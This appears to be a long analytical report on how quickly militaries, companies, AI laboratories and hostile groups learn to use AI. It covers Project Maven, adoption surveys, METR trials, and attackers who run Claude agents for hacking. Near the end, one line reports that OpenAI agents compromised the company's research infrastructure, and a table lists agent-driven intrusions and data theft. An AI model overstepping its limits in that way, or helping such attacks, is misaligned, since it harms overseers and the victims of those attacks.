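A researcher can test in an afternoon whether a model does better with different software around it, but an armed force that wants to use the model has to connect it to secret data, train staff and decide who may act on its output. The US military took roughly eight years to go from its first combat trials of AI that spots objects in video to relying on it in a large air war. It also added a language model to the same system in the 15 months or so before that war. Its other AI projects range from a chatbot service that more than half its personnel have tried to a drone program that delivered a fraction of what was promised.

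### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to apply AI to the problem and put a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, in charge. The first version used *computer vision*, software that finds and labels objects in images. A week after combat trials began, it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

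Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the platform Palantir built. The platform puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map, labels possible targets, and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike each one. A person checks the labels and orders the strike. Staff previously copied this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Cukor estimates that they spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

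Much of the learning took place in the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice. In 2020 its commander, General Michael Kurilla, told it to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps," as MeriTalk reports, and it began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for CSET, describes how soldiers and at least 21 companies improved Maven there. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, which ranged from simulations to live fire. Engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them. Sometimes two companies worked on the same task so the corps could compare the results. Kurilla judged progress by how efficiently the corps found and hit targets, rather than by whether the software met its development milestones.

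The German army of 1917 had similar advantages: frequent feedback, failures it could tolerate, and a commander willing to change procedures. The corps also met familiar resistance. The Army had first assigned Maven to an intelligence brigade, and moving it to the artillery took money that intelligence officers had planned to spend. Some soldiers said the software didn't work. With experience they learned when to trust it. They switched off algorithms when accuracy fell, and when a change in the weather made one algorithm worse, they worked with its developers to improve it.

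Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in US history. But the comparison is between an exercise and a real war. Probasco also withholds details of the system because the military still uses it, and doesn't name the interviewees. So outsiders can't check whether the 20 people did everything the 2,000 had done.

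Access to Maven then spread steadily. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a May 2024 contract extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025, 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has been opening it to more of its members since October.

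The number of people using the Maven Smart System had been doubling about every six months before the war with Iran began on February 28, and the next doubling took up to eight months. By this count the war did not trigger the growth in users, although James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, links this year's growth to it. The war did make people use Maven more heavily. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use rose 89 percent from one month to the next, and that the daily peak rose about 45-fold, to some 20 billion tokens.

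Those tokens came from the language models in Maven. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and 15 months later the military was using Claude to support strikes on Iran. Language models let staff ask the system questions in ordinary language, summarize reports and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The military probably added them quickly because Maven already had the data connections, users and procedures.

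### Did Maven change the war with Iran?

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war on Iran, according to an April 8 White House count reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Officials give much higher figures for how many targets staff could process with Maven's help.

| Measure | Targets per day |
|---|---|
| Processed before Maven | Fewer than 100 |
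| Processed with computer vision | 1,000 |
| Processed with computer vision and a language model | 5,000 |
| Struck in the first 24 hours of the war | More than 1,000 |
| Struck on average over 38 days | About 340 |
| Struck on average by Israel in Gaza, October 2023 | About 480 |

The processing figures come from an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven. CSIS attributes the claim of a fivefold gain from language models to a single anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and nobody has published data that would confirm it.

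Even if the figures are right, the last gain may have mattered little. US forces struck about 7 percent as many targets a day as they could supposedly process, and with computer vision alone they could have processed almost three times as many as they struck. Staff do need to examine more targets than they strike, because they reject some, but on most days the limit was probably something other than processing, such as aircraft, munitions, commanders' approval or a shortage of worthwhile targets. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

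The step from 100 to 1,000 looks more important, since 340 strikes a day would have overwhelmed the old process. However, Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, calculates that Israel kept up a faster average for 23 days in Gaza. Israel had its own AI targeting software, so the comparison shows that a force could reach this pace without Maven, but not whether it could do so without AI.

Steckler concludes that AI made American strikes faster and more numerous without bringing strategic success or changing how the United States fights. The number of targets struck is a poor measure of progress, as the number of bombs dropped was in Vietnam. But strategic success is a harsh test of a targeting system. The German assault methods of 1918 took ground very quickly, and most historians count them as effective even though Germany lost the war. Maven is probably effective if that means striking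 many more targets with the same staff, but there is no good evidence that it has improved the result of the campaign.

Better evidence may be secret. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense any examples of what Maven had produced during the war. A count of targets also doesn't show how many were mistakes. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Reports attribute the strike to out-of-date intelligence, which faster processing does not correct. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the military was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but had not yet connected them to the supply and procurement systems that a war of several months would require.

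If the strikes on Iran count as effective use, Maven's learning lag was about eight years, measured from its first combat trials. That is within the range of five to eleven years that armed forces took to learn to use tanks, carriers and guided bombs once they had suitable equipment. But the trials had shown only that software could label objects in video. The Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024 were the first good evidence that a small staff could run the whole targeting process with Maven. Measured from those exercises, the lag was two to three years.

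### A chatbot service for three million people

Everyday use has grown much faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its personnel commercial language models for office work and other tasks. Early in 2025, about 80,000 of them were using generative AI. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, cites Mazol as saying that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the 3 million had tried the site and about half a million used it nearly every day. Another official's figure, reported that same week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), is hard to reconcile with Mazol's total. The site began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August.

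These figures measure how many people can use the site and how regularly they do. Personnel had also used it to build 100,000 agents by April, but the Pentagon has not published what the agents do or how much time they save. A count of the telescope sights that the US Navy issued in the 1890s would likewise not show how much the sights helped. Half a million daily users is stronger evidence of usefulness than a count of issued equipment, since people rarely return every day to a tool that gives them nothing, but it doesn't show that the military fights or plans any better.

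Computing power may soon limit both GenAI.mil and Maven. The Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data center, and as of September Congress had not approved its plan for secure ones. Stanley told one audience that his biggest fear had shifted from the enemy to whether the department could keep up with demand.

After a presidential order in September required agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, the Pentagon renamed the office that runs these systems the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its leaders from its website. In November spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that the program's director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty. The new name changes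 little by itself, but the empty posts could slow the program, and outsiders now have less information to judge it by.

### Replicator and the postponed update

In 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator program to give troops thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vessels within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that had struggled against Russian jamming. They cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

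Two program officials told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame. Replicator had no budget of its own. Its leaders hoped that this would avoid new bureaucracy, but the armed services supplied the money and insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and two offices then managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its warhead. American factories also lacked capacity. Most of this delay came before any soldier could start learning. The drones that did arrive had no new doctrine to go with them, so units had to work out for themselves how to use them.

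In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthi movement off Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler, who heard this from one naval officer, treats the delay as a failure of doctrine and training. It may also have been good judgment, since a captain under missile attack has good reason to avoid unfamiliar software. The gunners of the XVIII Airborne Corps also refused to use AI at times, but they had practiced with it long enough to know when it was failing, experience the captain apparently lacked.

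### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler identifies eight barriers to military AI. Six fit the organizational, incentive and learning bottlenecks that slowed the Army's teams of Apache helicopters and Shadow drones. The other two are equipment limits. The last two columns of the table summarize Steckler's judgments, but Steckler did not group the barriers by bottleneck.

| Barrier | Example | Bottleneck | Does software escape it? | Would total war remove it? |
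|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed one Switchblade | Organizational | No | Mostly |
| Integration | Replicator drones arrived without doctrine | Organizational and learning | No | Very little |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Organizational | Mostly, if the tool is not lethal | Partly |
| Cultural inertia | Officers win promotion by avoiding failure | Incentive | No | Mostly, after a delay |
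| Political obstacles | Congress kept an old drone that the Air Force wanted to retire | Incentive | No | Mostly |
| Testing | A robot helicopter first flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Learning | Partly | Partly |
| Technical problems | Vision software does about 30 percent worse on small onboard computers than in the lab | Equipment | Partly | Partly |
| Industrial limits | American drones depend on Chinese parts | Equipment | Mostly, except for computing power | Partly |

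Maven's history shows that armed forces still face many barriers to using AI, even though software is easier to copy than a drone. In October 2022 an official complained that Congress was holding up Maven's move to new offices (Demarest 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the military had relied on one supplier and could not easily switch on another model in its classified systems.

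Incentives also work against the people the military most needs. Graduates of one Army program that trains AI specialists have had worse promotion prospects than the rest of the Army. Lessons from one experiment also don't always reach the next. GAO examined the Pentagon's wider effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services, and found in April 2025 that the services were duplicating work and knew little about the lessons of earlier experiments.

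Steckler expects a total war to remove political objections first, then much of the bureaucracy and, more slowly, cultural resistance. Limited wars have had less effect. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army and Marine Corps took several years to start seriously rewriting their doctrine for fighting insurgents.

Some safeguards are worth the delay they cause. Steckler defends testing, human control over lethal force, and minimum standards for what the military buys. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff of its testing office and 80 percent to the office's budget. The cuts could eventually slow adoption, because troops stop using tools that fail. In the Second World War the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before finishing its tests, and lost more of the aircraft to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

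Steckler draws on interviews with officials, soldiers, company staff and academics, and on personal service in Army aviation. These sources can show that a barrier exists but not how many months it adds, and the predictions about a total war are informed guesses. The report concentrates on autonomous drones, which Steckler ranks among the hardest uses of AI. A forecaster who applied its conclusions unchanged to office software or intelligence analysis would probably expect too long a delay.

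### Should armed forces reorganize around AI?

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back." It says this requires "re-inventing" how the military operates, not just adding AI to existing work. A month earlier, *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) had argued for waiting. Plummer, a former defense official who works for an AI policy advocacy group, points to two earlier attempts to redesign the US Army around a new technology. The divisions it built in the 1950s for nuclear battlefields were too small to keep fighting for long. In the early 2000s, the Army began reorganizing for Future Combat Systems, a planned force of automated vehicles whose technology never matured, and spent tens of billions of dollars before canceling it.

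Plummer would use AI now for intelligence, supply, training and administration, replace outdated computer systems, and let selected units experiment. Plummer would not reorganize the services until troops have tested the tools and trust them, or let AI help choose or strike targets until an independent team has tried to make it fail. AI that works well in business may fail in war, where data is poor and the enemy tries to deceive it. In one test, Marines got past an AI sensor by hiding in a cardboard box. Models have improved a great deal since Plummer wrote, but a better score on an ordinary test is weak evidence that a model can cope with deception.

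The two sides disagree less about whether to experiment than about when to commit the whole force. The history of the aircraft carrier supports experimenting early, but the US Navy didn't scrap its battleships to do so. Maven also partly fits Plummer's advice, because the military got faster targeting without redesigning its forces. Supporters of the strategy could answer that the gains stopped at targeting because the military didn't redesign its forces. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, an AI-first military should soon have far smaller targeting staffs. Such a cut would be a better sign of reorganization than any count of users.

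The argument for hurrying rests largely on China, but there is little public evidence of how well China uses AI. Steckler cites reports that the Chinese military is training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare," which means corrupting an enemy's data, exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms and attacking the infrastructure that stores and carries its data. These reports are evidence that China expects to fight an opponent that uses AI, but they do not show that China uses AI well itself. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so neither its rivals nor its own commanders have seen its new methods tested in battle.

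## How fast are companies and AI laboratories learning to use AI?

Companies have been slow to use AI, even though most can buy much the same models as the Pentagon and do not have to connect them to classified networks or decide who may order a strike. In the first months of 2026, more than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, at most one in five American firms used AI in any part of their business. AI laboratories have moved much faster. In January 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for about three hours for every hour its staff worked.

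### Any use, broad use and better results

The Census Bureau regularly surveys a representative sample of American firms about AI. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17 and 20 percent said they used it (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The figure was about 9 percent in mid-2025, but the question has changed since then. The bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and since November 2025 it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that uses AI only for its advertising may therefore be counted now, though it wasn't before. Some of the growth was real, because *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) finds that use rose 68 percent in the year to September 2025, before the question changed.

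A simple count of firms also gives a five-person roofing company the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by number of employees as well. Its figures cover November 2025 to January 2026.

| What is counted | Share of firms | Weighted by employees |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses AI in at least one business function | 18% | 32% |
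| Workers at the firm use AI in their tasks | 23% | 41% |
| Very large firms in information, professional services and finance that use AI | 50–60% | 60–70% |

Managers probably miss some of their staff's use of AI. In a separate survey cited by Allen, about 41 percent of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Firms that knew of any such use employed only about 41 percent of workers. For both figures to be right, nearly everyone at those firms would have to use it, and nobody at other firms could. The surveys cover somewhat different people and may define use differently, but unreported use probably explains part of the discrepancy.

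Only about 8 percent of all firms use AI in four or more functions. Of the firms that use it at all, 57 percent use it in three or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Firms had expected overall use to reach 22 percent within six months, but by early May it had not passed 20 percent.

None of this measures results. The working paper finds that firms with broader use do better commercially, but that may be because well-run firms adopt new tools sooner. Only 2 percent of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI. Cuts were more common where firms had put AI into more functions and invested more in it. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of tasks in which workers used AI made no significant difference to job cuts. One possible reason is that saving a worker an hour with a chatbot changes little about how a firm runs, while redesigning a whole function can change how many people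 it needs.

*The Deployment Wall* cites a bleaker figure from MIT's Project NANDA, which found in 2025 that about 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit or loss. The paper attributes this to six hurdles, from choosing a model and connecting it to company data to redesigning the work and getting staff to use it. If 60 percent of projects cleared each hurdle, fewer than 5 percent would clear all six. But the paper's pass rates are illustrative, and many other combinations would give the same result. Its author works for HCLTech, a technology services company that does this kind of work for clients. Few companies can isolate one pilot's effect on their profits, so many of these pilots may have had effects that nobody could measure.

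### Unused features or unneeded ones?

Heavy ChatGPT users use seven times as much reasoning as typical users, partly because they send more messages. OpenAI found that each of their messages also uses almost three times as much reasoning, which suggests that they ask harder questions. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber. Even among active ChatGPT Enterprise users, 19 percent had never used data analysis, 14 percent had never used reasoning and 12 percent had never used search.

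Some of these people may not need the features. A recruiter who never uses spreadsheets may have no use for data analysis, and someone building AI models has harder questions to ask than someone planning a holiday. OpenAI's comparison of countries has a similar problem. Subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam use the most reasoning on average, ahead of those in many richer countries. But OpenAI concedes that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually keen.

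OpenAI's best evidence that typical users could get more out of AI is a survey of 9,000 workers, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. This could also be because people whose work suits the features keep using them. A better test would train a random group of typical users and measure whether their work improved, rather than rely on their own estimates, because people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

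### The productivity J-curve

A firm's results can get worse while it learns to use AI. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day, and the firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around a new tool. Output falls to 90. If the redesign succeeds and all 100 workers then make 120 units a day, the firm recovers its lost output in six months and is ahead from then on. Economists call this the *productivity J-curve*, because a graph of output dips before it rises above its starting point. Factories that switched to electric power also had to spend a long time reorganizing before they saw most of the benefit.

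McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the curve in American manufacturing in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. They found that industrial AI lowered productivity and profits in the short run, but surviving plants that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster. The losses were mainly at older businesses, which fits Horowitz's expectation that older organizations are more rigid. About a third of the losses at older plants came from dropping structured production management, so those plants gave up practices that worked before they had learned to use AI well.

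The study covers the years before ChatGPT, and industrial AI requires changes to physical production that a chatbot does not. The J-curve is also easy to misuse, because a manager can describe any disappointing project as being at the bottom of the dip. A project that will pay off should show some progress before profits rise, such as fewer errors or less time per task.

### Experienced programmers, 2025 and 2026

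Programmers can start using an AI tool without reorganizing a factory, so one might expect them to skip most of the dip. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested this. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

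Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20 percent. They knew their code very well, so AI had less to add, and they had only moderate experience with AI tools. The trial cannot show whether the developers used good tools badly or the tools of early 2025 were not good enough for this work.

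METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

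The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true gain was larger. The refusals are good evidence that these developers had come to rely on AI, but weaker evidence that they worked faster with it, since the developers in the first trial were sure they were working faster when they were not.

In a later pilot, METR avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task and assigning models at random. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). One task with an easily measured result is weak evidence about most office work, but it suggests that a team could do some work nearly twice as fast just by switching models, without reorganizing.

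### Inside the AI laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic use their own agents to develop new models, and both published figures on this work in 2026. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September. Its November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gives new estimates of how often agents finish a research task without human help.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours, completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
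| OpenAI tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours, completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Agent use by the median OpenAI researcher, at list prices | Over $600 a day (mid-August) | $2,400 a day (October) |
| Anthropic research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

All of these figures are hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The success rate could therefore have risen because the agents improved or because the researchers learned what to ask of them. The second would be just as important to a forecaster interested in learning. Spending also rises when people switch to more expensive models. The Anthropic figure counts tasks that Claude mostly completed from a broad instruction under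 human supervision, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Some outside evidence suggests that this use changes results. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

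Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), mainly to keep it from competitors. Still, almost no other organization has let outsiders examine whether AI has affected its output. If METR is right, Anthropic was using AI effectively by October 2026.

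### Why the laboratories are faster

Laboratory staff can use new models before anyone else, and METR's pilot suggests that this alone could help a great deal on some tasks. But early access can't be the whole explanation, because within OpenAI, agent use has grown faster among researchers than among other teams.

The researchers' work may suit agents better because much of it is code, which an agent can run and correct. Even within research, success varies widely with the task. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. This is probably in part because an agent monitoring a training run can check a steady stream of measurements, while code for serving users has to be fast as well as correct, and some faults appear only under heavy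 use. Writing that code may also be harder, and OpenAI's figures do not separate the two explanations.

Researchers who build agents also know more about using them, and the agents now do some of the teaching. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In most companies, an employee whose AI tool fails has to find a colleague who understands it or give up.

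At list prices, each researcher's use of the agents costs $2,400 a working day, or about $600,000 a year. OpenAI pays only the cost of running the models, while an outside customer would have to justify paying something closer to the full price. OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months, though the choice was hypothetical.

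Laboratories have also had to slow down for safety. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because the model might be capable of hacking. Within a week, the computing power going to that class of model fell by 59 percent, but researchers offset about 85 percent of the drop by using other models. They could switch quickly because they already knew how to use the alternatives, whereas the Pentagon struggled to replace Claude on its classified networks.

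### The bottleneck moves

When AI speeds up one stage of research, work often piles up at the next. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, which the METR trial gives good reason to doubt. Scientists can observe their backlog more easily, though a longer one may also contain more bad ideas.

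Scientists' use of ChatGPT fits this account. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when the work required more expertise.

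The slower stages of a job limit how much AI can speed up the whole. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. A researcher who spends half the day coding, and codes ten times faster with AI, finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the whole job would go only twice as fast. In an online discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, about Anthropic's growing output of code, one participant described this limit on their own team, which could test product ideas more quickly but found good ones about as often as before.

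The limit is not fixed, because *p* can grow. Agents may take over some of the checking, and people can move their time to whatever is still slow. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. OpenAI is more cautious. It expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to be another limit. High-level planning was still a minimal part of its agents' work in August.

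Checking is already a burden in mathematics. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument, and it revised fourteen others. Finding such errors within a day is fast for mathematics, where computers can check many proofs. A company that used agents to draft hundreds of contracts would have no comparable way to check them by computer.

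### The quickest and the slowest

Anthropic and OpenAI released their coding agents to the public in the first half of 2025. Anthropic took at most about a year and a half from then to start using agents effectively. It took about eight months if counted from February 2026, when Claude led almost none of the company's research. Better models account for part of the change since February, so the learning itself may have taken less time.

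The delay is still growing for the slowest organizations. About 80 percent of American firms reported no use of AI in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Many are small businesses that may have little use for it. But even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, where people work mostly on computers, 40 to 50 percent reported no use in the winter of 2025–26. These firms are at least two years behind the laboratories, and probably more, because they will still have to learn to use AI well after they adopt it.

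People with the same employer and the same tools still differ widely in how much they use AI. In October 2026, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agents a day, nearly ten times as much as the median researcher.

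## How fast do criminals, spies and terrorists learn to use new tools, including AI?

Lone hackers have no procurement office and no staff to retrain, so they should avoid most of the delays that slow companies and armed forces, and with AI they largely have. Within about nine months of the first release of Anthropic's coding agent, a suspected state-sponsored group was using it to run a hacking campaign, and by August 2026 individual criminals were working in much the same way. Earlier hostile groups were sometimes slow. Fatah, the main faction of the Palestine Liberation Organization, took almost two decades to adopt suicide bombing. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and trained scientists, spent years on biological weapons that never worked.

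### Suicide terrorism: unable or unwilling?

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory predicts that young groups will have an advantage when an innovation costs little but requires a lot of reorganization. Suicide bombing is the theory's test case. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* cites an estimate of $150 for the materials in one attack. The demands on the organization are much greater. A group has to find people willing to kill themselves, change its training, and accept the loss of members it may need later. Its experts in older methods, such as hijacking, may also lose standing.

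Hezbollah began the first modern campaign of suicide attacks in Lebanon in 1982. Horowitz studied 233 groups that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person, and 41 of them had used suicide attacks by 2006. Religious groups up to five years old had an estimated 50 to 60 percent chance of adopting the method, compared with 27 percent at fifteen years and 15 percent at twenty-two. For other groups, the chance never passed 7.5 percent, and age made no significant difference. FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) compares the Provisional IRA, the Basque group ETA and the PLO to successful businesses that were stuck in old routines. Of the three, only the PLO adopted suicide attacks, through Fatah.

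Even groups willing to use suicide bombing needed teachers. In the 1990s al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but before its 1998 attacks on US embassies in East Africa it sent people to learn from Hezbollah, despite their religious differences. Members of Hamas apparently trained with Hezbollah after Israel deported them to Lebanon in 1992. Horowitz thinks such contacts explain why the method spread mostly among religious groups.

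Gilli and Gilli, in *Authors' Response*, object to how Horowitz measured age. He counted the years from a group's founding to 2006, even if the group had already dissolved, so one that existed only in 1983 has an age of 23. The falling percentages therefore compare groups founded at different times, rather than tracking groups as they grow old and rigid. Of the 41 adopters, 18 were founded after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Suicide bombing was famous by then, and some of these groups may have formed because their members wanted to use it.

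Gilli and Gilli think tactical need explains the pattern better, because groups turn to suicide attacks when ordinary attacks can't get through. They measured need by the number of tanks and other armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Groups facing armies with more armored vehicles per soldier were more likely to adopt suicide attacks. With this measure included, Horowitz's variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine versions of the analysis. About 77 percent of suicide attacks hit military, police or political targets, which usually have guards.

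Horowitz replied that the theory's main prediction is about whether a group formed before or after the method appeared, because older groups had settled into other ways of fighting. He also pointed out that tanks have little to do with how well an enemy protects a police station or a bus, and that the armored-vehicle data end in 2001, before the decade with the most suicide attacks. Gilli and Gilli concede that their measure is imperfect but know of no better one.

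The founding dates in Horowitz's data can't show whether a group was flexible or just formed when everybody already knew about suicide bombing. But tactical need doesn't easily explain why Hamas adopted it years before Fatah, since both were fighting Israel. Fatah's leaders were also negotiating with Israel for much of the 1990s, so they may not have wanted to use it. Many of the 192 groups that never used it may not have wanted to either.

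### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo clearly wanted biological and chemical weapons, had a large fortune, and recruited trained scientists. Its work on biological weapons in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Its chemical weapons did more harm, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed at least 13 people and injured thousands, but even that fell far short of what the sect had planned. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 Center for a New American Security study, attributed much of the failure to a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people gain by doing a job and find hard to write down.

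Aum was a young group, which may have made it flexible, but flexibility did not give it laboratory skill. Hacking is much easier to learn by trial and error than laboratory work, because an attacker usually finds out within seconds whether a command worked. Once somebody has turned a hacking skill into software, anyone can copy it.

### What attackers have done with AI

At first, most attackers used AI to prepare for attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. 69 percent of them had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5 percent had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Better detection may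 explain some of the rise. The rating also measures how worrying the activity is, not whether an attack succeeded.

The attackers' own skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score. The highest-scoring attacker was a group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. It used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk attackers each did, but its scaffolding set it apart. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools so that the agent could scout a network, break in, and decide what to steal. It broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries.

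Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. By then, every class of attacker the company investigated was using this method.

| Attacker | What AI agents did | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Ran phishing, and rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it | More than 20 organizations targeted |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Did nearly all the work of stealing login tokens through a software provider | More than 40 companies' tokens in about 34 hours |
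| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched security products for unknown flaws, even while the operators were away | More than a dozen possible flaws in one month |
| One French-speaking activist | Scouted political websites and checked code for weaknesses | About 140,000 records from one campaign platform |

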